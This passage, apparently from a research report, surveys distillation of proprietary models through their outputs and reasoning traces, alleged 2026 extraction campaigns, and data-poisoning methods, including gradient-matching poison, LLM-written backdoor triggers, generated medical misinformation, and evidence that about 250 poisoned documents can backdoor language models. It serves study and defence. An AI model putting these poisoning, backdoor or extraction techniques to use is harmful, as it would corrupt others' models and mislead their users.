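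The theoretical argument that LoRD needs fewer queries is less convincing. Liang and colleagues calculate that covering every possible text would take on the order of $V^{N_Q}\cdot V^{N_R}$ queries with next-token training and $V^{N_Q}\cdot C$ with LoRD, where $V$ is the vocabulary size, $N_Q$ and $N_R$ are the lengths of the prompt and the answer, and $C$ is a constant. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of only ten tokens, even $V^{N_Q}$ is about $10^{47}$. No attacker comes close to covering every text, so these formulas are little help in estimating how many queries LoRD would save in practice. Liang and colleagues also expect both methods to reach the same result with enough data, so any advantage has to come from learning faster.

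### What reasoning traces added

The copies that Gudibande and co-authors studied learned mostly from ordinary chat answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, together with several smaller models distilled from it. DeepSeek owned R1, so it could use the model's complete reasoning traces. It made the smaller models by fine-tuning public models on about 800,000 examples, of which about 600,000 involved reasoning and had passed a check for correctness.

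One student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same public model with reinforcement learning instead of traces, the model solved 47.0%. For a model of this size, training on a stronger model's reasoning was far more effective than reinforcement learning alone.

A much smaller dataset also worked in *s1* (2025), by Niklas Muennighoff and co-authors. They gathered about 59,000 questions, selected 1,000 that were well written, difficult and varied, and collected reasoning traces for these from a Google Gemini model that displayed them at the time. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples raised a 32-billion-parameter public model's score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0%. Fine-tuning on a random 1,000 of the 59,000 gave 36.7%, and using all of them gave 53.3%. AIME 2024 has only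 30 problems, so careful selection produced four more correct answers than random selection, and the full set produced one more than careful selection.

These results changed the assessment of this method because the students improved on problems with checkable answers, where a convincing style does not raise the score. But the results do not overturn the earlier finding about pretrained models. The students were larger than those in the 2023 study and started out much better at mathematics. Since a thousand examples could hardly have taught them the subject, they probably already knew most of the necessary mathematics and learned from the traces how to apply it over many steps.

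### OpenAI's comparison of summaries and exact reasoning

Several providers now hide their models' reasoning. OpenAI shows users a summary instead. In a study published on 20 November 2026, OpenAI used programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks to test how much an attacker loses by having only the summary.

The teacher was a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship. Every training run started from the same pretrained student. In one version, the student learned from what users normally see, which OpenAI lists as final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions (exchanges between a model and the software it operates). In the other, the student learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces. Both students then received a small amount of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions.

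OpenAI measured the students' abilities with two security benchmarks. One, ExploitBench, tests how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as web browsers. The figures below come from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). The inference budget is the amount of output the student may produce while working on a problem. The largest budget was about 520,000 weighted tokens.

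| Benchmark | Stage of training | Inference budget | Student with summaries | Student with exact traces | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | After fine-tuning | Largest | 13.9% | 20.3% | +6.4 |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | Largest | 26.2% | 36.0% | +9.8 |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | About 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% | −4.4 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After fine-tuning | Largest | 1.5% | 13.3% | +11.8 |
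| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | Largest | 30.6% | 38.4% | +7.8 |

With the largest budget, exact traces gave better results on both benchmarks, before and after reinforcement learning. With smaller budgets, they gave better results before reinforcement learning but worse results after it. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that, after reinforcement learning, the student with exact traces was ahead only at the largest budget tested. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* less precisely describes an advantage at "higher inference budgets".

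One possible explanation is that a student trained on long traces learns to reason at length and runs out of space before it reaches a solution, while a student trained on summaries learns to reason more briefly. The scores are consistent with this explanation but are not enough to confirm it.

The table also shows that, at the largest budget, further training with reinforcement learning raised the score of the student with summaries by 12.3 points on ExploitBench and 29.1 on SEC-bench Pro. Both gains are larger than the advantage of exact traces over summaries at either stage. An attacker with summaries who used some reinforcement learning therefore scored well above one with exact traces who stopped after fine-tuning.

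OpenAI concluded that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber capabilities, and it is still testing other students and training procedures. The conclusion is reasonable for attackers who can afford long outputs, who would also get the most from the model. But the study compares two kinds of distillation, so it does not measure how much a student gains from distillation overall. The student trained on summaries also saw how the teacher used its tools, and in security work the commands may contain much of the solution. OpenAI also sells access to the models it is protecting, and the result supports its decision to hide their reasoning.

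Independent researchers reached a less favourable conclusion about hiding a model's reasoning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that data readily available from current interfaces improved a student model's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces did, once the student had also been trained with reinforcement learning. They argue that tests of a defence should include this extra training because a real attacker would do it.

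Both studies found that fine-tuning alone underestimates what an attacker can achieve with visible outputs. They differ on whether exact traces still help after further training. OpenAI studied security tasks and used only light reinforcement learning, so longer training might have closed the remaining gap. The gap may also exist because difficult security tasks depend on details that a summary leaves out. Neither study settles this question for other subjects.

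### The campaigns that providers alleged in 2026

In 2026, American providers accused several Chinese companies of distilling their models on a large scale. In February, according to Just Security, OpenAI told the US House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect outputs systematically.

The same month, Anthropic made more detailed accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

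The campaigns differed in size and purpose. Anthropic attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, which it believes was targeting coding and tool use. It attributes more than 3.4 million to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and says these targeted coding, data analysis, computer vision and computer use. DeepSeek's campaign was smaller, at over 150,000 exchanges, but more varied. According to Anthropic, some of DeepSeek's requests sought step-by-step reasoning, some had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and others asked Claude to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would be acceptable under censorship.

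The grading requests are the clearest example of an attacker collecting judgments instead of answers. Anthropic also describes labs using Claude to write tens of thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, which the surrogate then has to solve itself.

More accusations followed. In April, ASIS International reported on a White House memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, described a coordinated, industrial-scale effort using tens of thousands of accounts. In June, Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of distillation too, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic's September threat report attributed seven distillation campaigns to China-based labs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*.

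One of the September allegations involves a different source of inputs. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to relay almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic within ten days. If Moonshot's customers wrote those requests, Moonshot had real questions from the people it wanted to serve and didn't need to synthesise any. A company with a popular product can use such requests to avoid much of the distribution shift that generated prompts might introduce.

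On 30 September, OpenAI described a campaign aimed at its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* traces the earliest activity to the first week of July. Requests rose sharply on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 that fitted an extraction pattern. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI found related activity across more than 15,000 users and had stopped all of it by 28 July. OpenAI has since reported that such attempts rarely succeed against its newest models.

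### What the numbers measure

The providers can count requests and accounts on their own systems, but the totals depend on how they separate distillation from ordinary heavy use, which outsiders cannot check. The numbers are also not comparable, because Anthropic counted exchanges, most of which presumably produced an answer, while OpenAI counted attempts, which Tom's Hardware reports were "not necessarily successful", and gave no success rate.

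Identifying who was responsible takes more inference. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its February attributions, which it based on network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that metadata in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. OpenAI was more cautious about the July activity. It attributed a core cluster to individuals associated with Moonshot, but was unsure whether everyone involved belonged to a single group. Neither company has said how many users in the July campaign had links to Moonshot.

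It is unknown how much the data improved anyone's model. The strongest evidence linking a campaign to a model concerns MiniMax. Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and found that the timing matched the company's public plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. This suggests that whoever ran the campaign wanted the best available outputs, but it does not show how many examples remained after filtering or what MiniMax's model would have been like without them. Anthropic also claims that Chinese labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but does not measure that share.

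The published experiments give a rough idea of what such quantities could do. Anthropic's total of 16 million exchanges is about 300 times the size of the Alpaca dataset, and even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are 150 times as many as *s1* used. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would contain 16 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported using to pretrain its V3 model. However, carefully chosen data can have a disproportionately large effect late in training. The student models in the published experiments started far behind their teachers, so a company whose model is already close to the target probably gains less from each example.

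Reuters reviewed more than 300 documents from China, including research papers, patents, company filings and job advertisements, which offer evidence that doesn't depend on the American companies. Arab48's *تقطير النماذج* (2026) reports that the documents describe researchers using advanced American models to answer questions, write programs and solve complex problems, and turning the results into training data. Some companies are developing software to automate the process. The documents indicate that distillation has spread from academic experiments into industry, though a patent or job advertisement cannot confirm a particular provider's account of who sent which requests. Arab48 adds that the technique transfers specific skills but cannot reproduce everything an advanced model can do.

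### Similar reasoning and the case for the defence

In August 2026, researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS Research and the security company Snyk looked for signs of distillation in the models themselves. They had recovered some hidden reasoning from proprietary models through a weakness that the providers have since addressed. They gave open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, 90 questions, each with the first few words of the recovered reasoning, and compared what the models wrote next.

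For certain prompts, Moonshot's Kimi K3 produced text strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, showed no similarity to the Claude model, which makes it less likely that all reasoning models simply write alike. But the researchers said their work "cannot causally establish distillation", The Indian Express reports. Kimi K3 could have learned the same phrases from Claude outputs that other people had posted online, or from a dataset that someone else had distilled. The lack of similarity also doesn't rule out distillation in the other two models, since a developer can rewrite traces before training on them.

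Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 through distillation. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, thought it was "too early" that month to judge whether his company's models had been the source, Tom's Hardware reports. OpenAI's attribution in September does not directly contradict the denial, because it concerns people associated with Moonshot, not how the company trained K3. The surge of requests in late July may also have come too late to affect K3, which people were already arguing about that month.

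Others defend distillation itself. Fudan University (2026) describes it as a widely accepted industry technique and puts the American term "adversarial distillation" in quotation marks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called distillation "an important principle of how the open source ecosystem works" and warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage. The technique is not illegal in itself, and American companies rely on it too. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, notes that Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller models that it released openly, and that OpenAI offers its customers tools for distillation.

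Anthropic accepts that distillation is widely used and legitimate. It objects to false accounts, breaches of its terms and the loss of safeguards. The first two depend on what each provider permits, so it is hard to tell acceptable distillation from unacceptable distillation by the technique alone. In its coverage of the February accusations, Fortune (2026) asked where industry standard practice begins.

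The argument about safeguards applies whether or not the copying is permitted. OpenAI's study supports part of it, since student models trained on ordinary coding and defensive work gained skills that also apply to attacks. Whether a copy refuses dangerous requests is a separate matter. A student model can learn to refuse from examples of refusals, but an attacker has little reason to collect them and can train the copy further in any way they like.

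## Generating poisoned training examples

Some attackers make poisoned examples by calculating which changes to the data would have the most effect. Others use a program or a language model to produce ordinary-looking examples of the behaviour they want. Research on the first method has dealt mainly with image classifiers.

### A problem inside a problem

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label one particular photograph of an otter as a dog. They can slightly alter a few training images, but the victim trains the model. To judge an alteration, the attacker has to know which weights the victim will end up with, and these depend on the alteration. This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimization contains another. In the notation of Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, the attacker solves

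$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal C}\;\mathcal L\big(F(x^t,\theta(\Delta)),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)\quad\text{with}\quad\theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_\theta\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $x^t$ is the otter photograph, $y^{\text{adv}}$ is the label "dog", and $\Delta_i$ is the change to training image $x_i$, whose label $y_i$ stays the same. $\mathcal C$ is the set of changes too small to be noticed. The right-hand side is the victim's training, which produces the weights $\theta(\Delta)$. The left-hand side is the attacker's loss, which is low when the trained model $F$ classifies the otter as a dog.

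Trial and error would take far too long. One percent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images with 3,072 values each, or about 1.5 million numbers. If each training run took an hour, changing each number and retraining the classifier would take about 175 years for a single step. The attacker could in principle trace the effect of each change back through every update of the victim's training, but this also requires too much computation for a deep network. Practical attacks either target a model simple enough for an exact calculation or replace the inner problem with one that requires less computation.

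### Moving one example

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible, and only the examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it determine where it lies. If one of these examples moves slightly, so does the boundary, and a formula gives the change. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) used this formula to calculate poisoned training examples.

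The attacker copies an example from one class, gives it the other class's label, and adjusts it to raise the loss on a separate validation set:

$$\max_{x_c}\;\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max\big(0,\;1-y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\big)$$

Here $x_c$ is the poisoned example, $f_{x_c}$ is the SVM trained with it, and $y_k$ is the correct label of validation example $x_k$, either 1 or −1. A validation example adds nothing to the sum if the SVM puts it well on the correct side of the decision boundary, and adds more the further it lies on the wrong side. After each small step, the attacker updates the SVM and recalculates the best direction.

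The researchers tested pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they illustrate, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than one randomly mislabeled image did. But one image in about 100 is a large share of a training set, and the attacker needed full knowledge of the learning algorithm and the training data. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey, also notes this restriction.

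### Matching gradients

A deep network learns from gradients, which give the direction in which to move its weights. An attacker who could add the otter photograph with the label "dog" would produce the gradient they want, but a human checker might notice the label. Geiping and colleagues instead alter correctly labelled dog photographs until training on them moves the weights in nearly the same direction. If $g_t$ is the gradient from the mislabelled otter and $g_p$ is the sum of the gradients from the poisoned photographs, the attacker minimises

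$$\mathcal B=1-\frac{\langle g_t,\,g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}.$$

This is 0 when the two directions are the same and 1 when they are at right angles.

Suppose a network had only two weights, and training on the mislabelled otter would change them by 3 and −4. One altered dog photograph changes them by 2 and −1, and another by 1 and −3. Together, the two photographs change the weights by exactly as much as the otter would, so $\mathcal B$ is 0. A real network has millions of weights, and the match is only approximate.

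The attacker needs one trained network, whose weights stay fixed while the images change. They start with random alterations and adjust them 250 times, keeping every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value, where $\epsilon$ is usually 8 or 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. They do this eight times and use the set of alterations with the lowest $\mathcal B$.

The match holds for one set of weights, but the victim starts from random weights and passes through many others. Geiping and colleagues prove that the victim's training will also reduce the attacker's loss if the directions stay aligned and the training steps are small enough. The method does not guarantee this alignment, but in their measurements the average alignment stayed positive throughout training for the poisoned model and not for the clean one.

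The attacker altered 1% of CIFAR-10, and the victim trained a model on it from scratch. The table shows how often that model gave the target photograph the attacker's chosen label. Poison Frogs and Bullseye Polytope make the poisoned images resemble the target photograph in the network's internal features. MetaPoison approximates the bilevel problem by simulating a few steps of training.

| Attack | Small network, $\epsilon=32$ | ResNet-18, $\epsilon=16$ |
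|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90.00% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Poison Frogs | 52.50% | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison | 35.00% | 42.50% |

Success was lower on a separate benchmark with a limit of 8. Poison calculated on a ResNet-18 worked 45% of the time against the same type of network, 36% against MobileNet-V2 and 8% against VGG11. Calculating it on six networks, two of each type, raised success against VGG11 to 35%. Developers also distort the poison when they randomly shift and flip images during ordinary training. In one test, this lowered success from 100% to 32.5%. Simulating the same changes while calculating the poison raised it to 91.25%.

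Gradient matching was also much faster than MetaPoison, which uses 24 networks and needs computation equivalent to about 8,900 passes through the training data. Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would take over 500 days on one graphics processor for ImageNet, while their own gradient matching attack took less than four hours. They altered 0.05% of the training images by at most 8 levels per pixel, and 80% of attacks on a newly trained ResNet-18 succeeded.

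The attack was less reliable against a commercial service. The researchers uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML without knowing which network it would train. The attacker's class was the model's top answer in one run out of five, even with a limit of 32. The attack in these experiments also targets individual photographs chosen in advance, and each new target requires a new calculation.

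### Generators that produce poison

A trained generator can produce more poisoned examples without repeating the whole calculation for each one. *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes an attacker who wants to lower a model's overall accuracy. The paper's direct method slightly changes each pixel of a poisoned image in turn, updates the target model and measures the effect on its loss. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so adjusting the whole image once requires 784 measurements.

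Yang and colleagues' faster method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. The attacker adds the autoencoder's output to the target model's training data, updates the target once, and uses the target's gradients and the change in its loss to improve the autoencoder. This produced poison up to 239.38 times faster than the direct method, with a slightly smaller drop in the target's accuracy. However, the attacker had to know the target's weights, and the poison was easy to spot because it caused unusually high losses during training, which they proposed using as a warning sign.

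Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, added a term for concealment. Their system, pGAN, has three networks. A generator $\mathcal G$ makes poisoned examples, a discriminator $\mathcal D$ tries to distinguish them from real ones, and a classifier $\mathcal C$ stands in for the target. They solve

$$\min_{\mathcal G}\Big[\alpha\max_{\mathcal D}V+(1-\alpha)\max_{\mathcal C}W\Big],$$

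where $V$ is high when the discriminator can identify the poison, and $W$ is high when the classifier fits its mixture of real and poisoned examples well. The generator tries to lower both. Because training updates the three networks in turn, the generator responds to the current classifier and avoids simulating a complete training run for each change.

The attacker chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 to balance concealment against damage. At 1, the system is an ordinary GAN and makes realistic examples, while at 0 it makes no attempt to avoid detection. The researchers illustrated this with two overlapping groups of points and a simple classifier. At $\alpha=0.2$, the poisoned points gathered near the boundary between the groups but still resembled real points. At $\alpha=0$, they were far from the real points, where a filter could easily find them.

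Muñoz-González and colleagues tested pGAN on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST against a filter that removed outliers before training. If $\alpha$ was too high, the poisoned examples did little damage, and if it was too low, the filter removed most of them. They assumed that the attacker can choose the labels and knows everything about the target, though they call complete knowledge unrealistic in most cases.

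*Generative Poisoning Using Random Discriminators* (van Vlijmen, Kolmus and colleagues, 2022) trains a generator against a network with random, untrained weights. The generator adds faint patterns that make images artificially easy to classify, so a model can learn the patterns instead of the objects and then do badly on normal images. Once trained, the generator poisons each image in one pass and needs no labels. It was also faster to train than an earlier generator, Deep-Confuse, and about as effective.

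*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes generative methods as intended to produce an unlimited supply of poisoned examples with less computation than direct optimization. It also reports that researchers have used GANs to make false interaction records that change the rankings in a recommendation system for cloud services. The attacker has to train the generator first, so these methods save the most computation when the attacker needs many examples.

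### Editing data by a fixed rule

Some poisoned examples can be made without any calculation on the victim model's weights. Lapid and Dubin (2025) attacked ControlNet in *Losing Control*. ControlNet is an addition to image generators that lets a user guide a picture with a sketch or a map of its edges. A program adds a small mark to a training image, recalculates the edge map and pairs the map with an explicit image. A model trained on such pairs learns to produce explicit content when the mark is present.

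The researchers used 1,000 training images, so a poison rate of 1% means ten images. Training ran for up to 100 passes, so the model may have trained on each poisoned pair 100 times. At this poison rate, the attack's success rates on ImageNet were 90% with the older version of Stable Diffusion and 91% with the newer one. On photographs of celebrities, they were 64% and 98%. With the newer version and the celebrity photographs, success fell from 98% at a poison rate of 1% to 74% at 5%, then rose to 92% at 10%. The researchers tested on only 100 images, so chance may explain part of this variation.

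An attacker can also change how often features occur together without changing how often each one occurs, as Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) do in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*. Suppose that in a set of 1,000 portraits, half the people are smiling and half wear glasses, with no correlation between the two. Then 250 portraits have both features, 250 have neither, 250 have only a smile, and 250 have only glasses. The attacker alters 50 of the smile-only portraits and 50 of the glasses-only portraits so that 50 of these 100 have both features and 50 have neither. Half of the people in the full set still smile and half still wear glasses, but the correlation between the features has risen from 0 to 0.2.

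Mohus and colleagues found that two image generators reproduced such altered associations with little change in image quality. Checking each feature separately would miss the attack. But the attacker in this example had to alter 10% of the portraits and know how common the features were in the whole dataset, so the attack is less practical against a large collection with many contributors.

### Poison written by language models

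Gradient methods are hard to apply to text, but a language model can easily rewrite a passage in a given style. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (Wencong You et al., 2023) uses this ability to study clean-label backdoors in text classifiers. In its attack, LLMBkd, a language model rewrites training texts in a chosen style, which serves as the trigger, while keeping their meaning and correct labels. If enough of the positive reviews in a training set have the same unusual style, a classifier may learn to associate that style with positive reviews and label a negative review written in it as positive.

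The attacker cannot force the classifier to rely on the style, because the words in a positive review are already enough to predict its label. You et al. therefore ran the candidates through a clean classifier and selected those it was least likely to label correctly. A model trained on these examples is more likely to rely on the style. The researchers reported high success rates across many styles after poisoning a small share of the training data, and the attacker did not have to train a generator.

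Fluent text also makes the poison harder for people to notice. In *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* (2023), Jiazhao Li and co-authors used language models to rewrite texts, and the model's own wording served as the trigger. Across five datasets, the attack worked about as well as older methods, and people judged it less conspicuous. But the attack also changed the labels, so a reader who checked them against the texts could still find the poison.

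For a chatbot, the subject of a question can serve as the trigger. Jun Yan and co-authors tested this in 2023 on instruction data of the kind used for Alpaca. They had a language model write questions about a politician and answer them with an additional instruction to be negative. They then removed that instruction, so each example looked like an ordinary question with an opinionated answer. Adding 52 of these examples, 0.1% of the training set, raised the share of negative answers about the politician from 0% to 40%.

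More recently, researchers have automated the whole process with AI agents. *AutoBackdoor* (2025), by Yige Li and co-authors, describes an agent that chooses a trigger, writes the poisoned data and fine-tunes a model on it. The paper reports success rates above 90% with a small number of poisoned examples, including against GPT-4o. Because the agent controlled the fine-tuning, the study does not test whether an agent could get its examples into a dataset that someone else had collected.

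### Generated medical misinformation

False articles in training data can change a model's answers without any trigger. Alber and co-authors tested this in a paper published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, the researchers simulated an attack on The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. They had a language model write false medical articles, added them to the collection and trained models on the result.

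Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that 150,000 articles were generated within 24 hours. In one experiment, 2,000 articles with false claims about vaccines replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%. This increased harmful content by 4.8%. At the reported speed, generating the 2,000 articles would take about 19 minutes.

The effect is much weaker than that of a successful backdoor, which changes nearly every answer that follows the trigger. But the weaker effect can reach anyone who asks about the subject. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US health agency, concludes that even a small amount of misinformation could produce models that endanger patients. The study measured the models' answers, not harm to patients.

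Standard medical benchmarks failed to identify the poisoned models, probably because they mostly consist of multiple-choice questions about medicine as a whole. If 10 of 1,000 questions concern vaccines, a model that gets all 10 wrong loses only one percentage point. A model can also choose the correct option from a list and still repeat a false claim when it writes a longer answer. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that GPT-4o also scored about the same on standard medical benchmarks before and after fine-tuning on poisoned data.

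Alber and co-authors got better results by checking the models' individual answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical terms such as drugs and diseases. In a simulation, this caught 91.9% of the malicious content, according to NYU Langone.

### Does a larger model need more poison?

Alber and co-authors measured the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, as did most earlier studies. If an attack needs a fixed percentage, the attacker has to produce more text for a larger training set. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether backdoor attacks need a fixed percentage.

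Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and twice as much text. To create a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

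A program made each document from the beginning of an ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of a model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and an increase of more than 50 meant the output had clearly deteriorated. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

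The table compares this result with the assumption that an attacker needs to poison 0.1% of the training data, the share that Yiming Zhang and colleagues used in a 2024 study of pretraining. The last column is based on Souly and colleagues' average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

| Model size | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the data | Documents needed for 0.1% of the data |
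|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

A second set of experiments used a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. The researchers resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from a saved copy, with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, but the model needed more of them when many appeared in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model may need several updates to learn the behaviour, and a batch with many poisoned examples uses them all in one update.

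The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The researchers generated the harmful answers for the poisoned examples with jailbroken language models, whose safeguards they had bypassed. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. They found a similar pattern when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface.

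So few examples may be enough because the trigger is rare. Clean documents almost never contain it, so even a large number of them gives the model little evidence against the behaviour. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution from the additional clean text.

### Limits of the fixed number

The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, about 1/57 of the 14.8 trillion used to train DeepSeek V3. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant across the sizes tested but could rise in larger models, so the finding does not show that 250 documents would compromise a current commercial model.

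The backdoors were also simple, since producing gibberish or changing language takes no planning and is easy to measure. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action only in certain situations, would require more data. A developer who looked for unusual text would also easily notice their gibberish documents.

Most commercial models go through further training after pretraining, and the study did not test whether a pretraining backdoor survives it. In the language-switching experiment, continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps gradually weakened the backdoor. The speed of this decline depended on how the researchers had distributed the poison, but they could not explain the pattern. Earlier evidence is mixed. Zhang and co-authors found that a gibberish backdoor survived two kinds of later training in models of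 up to 7 billion parameters. Evan Hubinger and co-authors found in 2024 that backdoors persisted better in larger models, but they had not inserted theirs during pretraining.

### What remains for automation to do

If an attacker needs only 250 documents, one person could write them by hand. Under the 0.1% assumption, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 155,000 documents, which would hardly be possible to write without automation. Needing only a small, fixed number of documents therefore makes the attack easier but removes one of the main reasons to generate text at scale.

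The attacker still has to get the documents into the training set. Developers do not collect every web page, and they discard much of what they collect. If only 1% of the attacker's pages survive, the attacker must publish 25,000 to get 250 into the data. Automation can produce that many pages and vary them enough that a duplicate filter does not remove them together. An attacker who can edit a source that developers trust needs fewer documents. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and co-authors that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia.

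The fixed number may not apply to misinformation either. A false claim about vaccines competes with accurate text about vaccines, and a larger training set usually contains more accurate text. If the attacker needed 0.001% of the data at any size, as in the vaccine experiment, a training set of 14.8 trillion tokens would require about 296,000 articles of the same length. At the rate Alber and co-authors generated articles, producing that many would take two days. Automation would therefore be much more useful for spreading a false belief than for planting a backdoor, unless the number of articles needed is also fixed.

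Optimization might reduce the number of poisoned examples needed or make them harder to recognise. *Winter Soldier* (2025), by Wassim Bouaziz and co-authors, applies gradient-based optimization to language model pretraining. A model trained on the poison learns to give a chosen response to a prompt, although neither appears in the training data. A developer cannot find such poison by searching for the response, but making it takes more computing than having a language model write articles.

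### The Pravda network

The best-known alleged attempt to influence language models with mass-produced text is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media channels in dozens of languages, mostly by automated copying and translation. Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024. In 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites had few human readers, the non-profit suggested they might be intended for AI systems.

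NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers, and 56 of the 450 answers linked to the network's articles.

Maxim Alyukov and co-authors found a much smaller effect in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They put 13 questions to four chatbots. False claims appeared in 5% of the answers, and references to the network's sites appeared in 8%, usually with a warning that the source was unreliable. The references appeared mainly when reputable outlets had published little on the subject. The researchers found little evidence of successful manipulation and concluded that the chatbots were probably filling gaps in the available information.

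Differences in the questions probably account for part of the gap. NewsGuard used neutral questions, leading questions, and requests from someone trying to spread the claim. Alyukov and co-authors criticised it for not publishing its prompts. Their own study was small and covered fewer chatbots.

Neither study shows that the network changed a model's weights. Many chatbots search the web before answering, and a link to an article suggests that the chatbot found it this way. Someone could test for poisoning by asking the same questions with web search turned off and comparing models trained before and after the articles appeared.

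The number of articles alone is weak evidence of poisoning. If each had 500 tokens and a developer kept a full year's output, they would make up about 0.012% of a 14.8-trillion-token training set, 12 times the share in the vaccine experiment. But the articles cover many subjects, and many are copies or translations of the same material, which developers routinely try to remove. Volume may matter more for web search, because the more subjects the network covers, the more there may be on which a chatbot finds little else.

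## How poison spreads through other people's synthetic data

Developers often train models on text or images that another model has generated. If an attacker has compromised that upstream model, its output may carry the attacker's content into the training data of the developer's downstream model. The developer writes the prompts and pays for the generation, so the attacker only has to supply the original poison. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that synthetic datasets are usually too large to check in full.

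### Why ordinary poison rarely spreads

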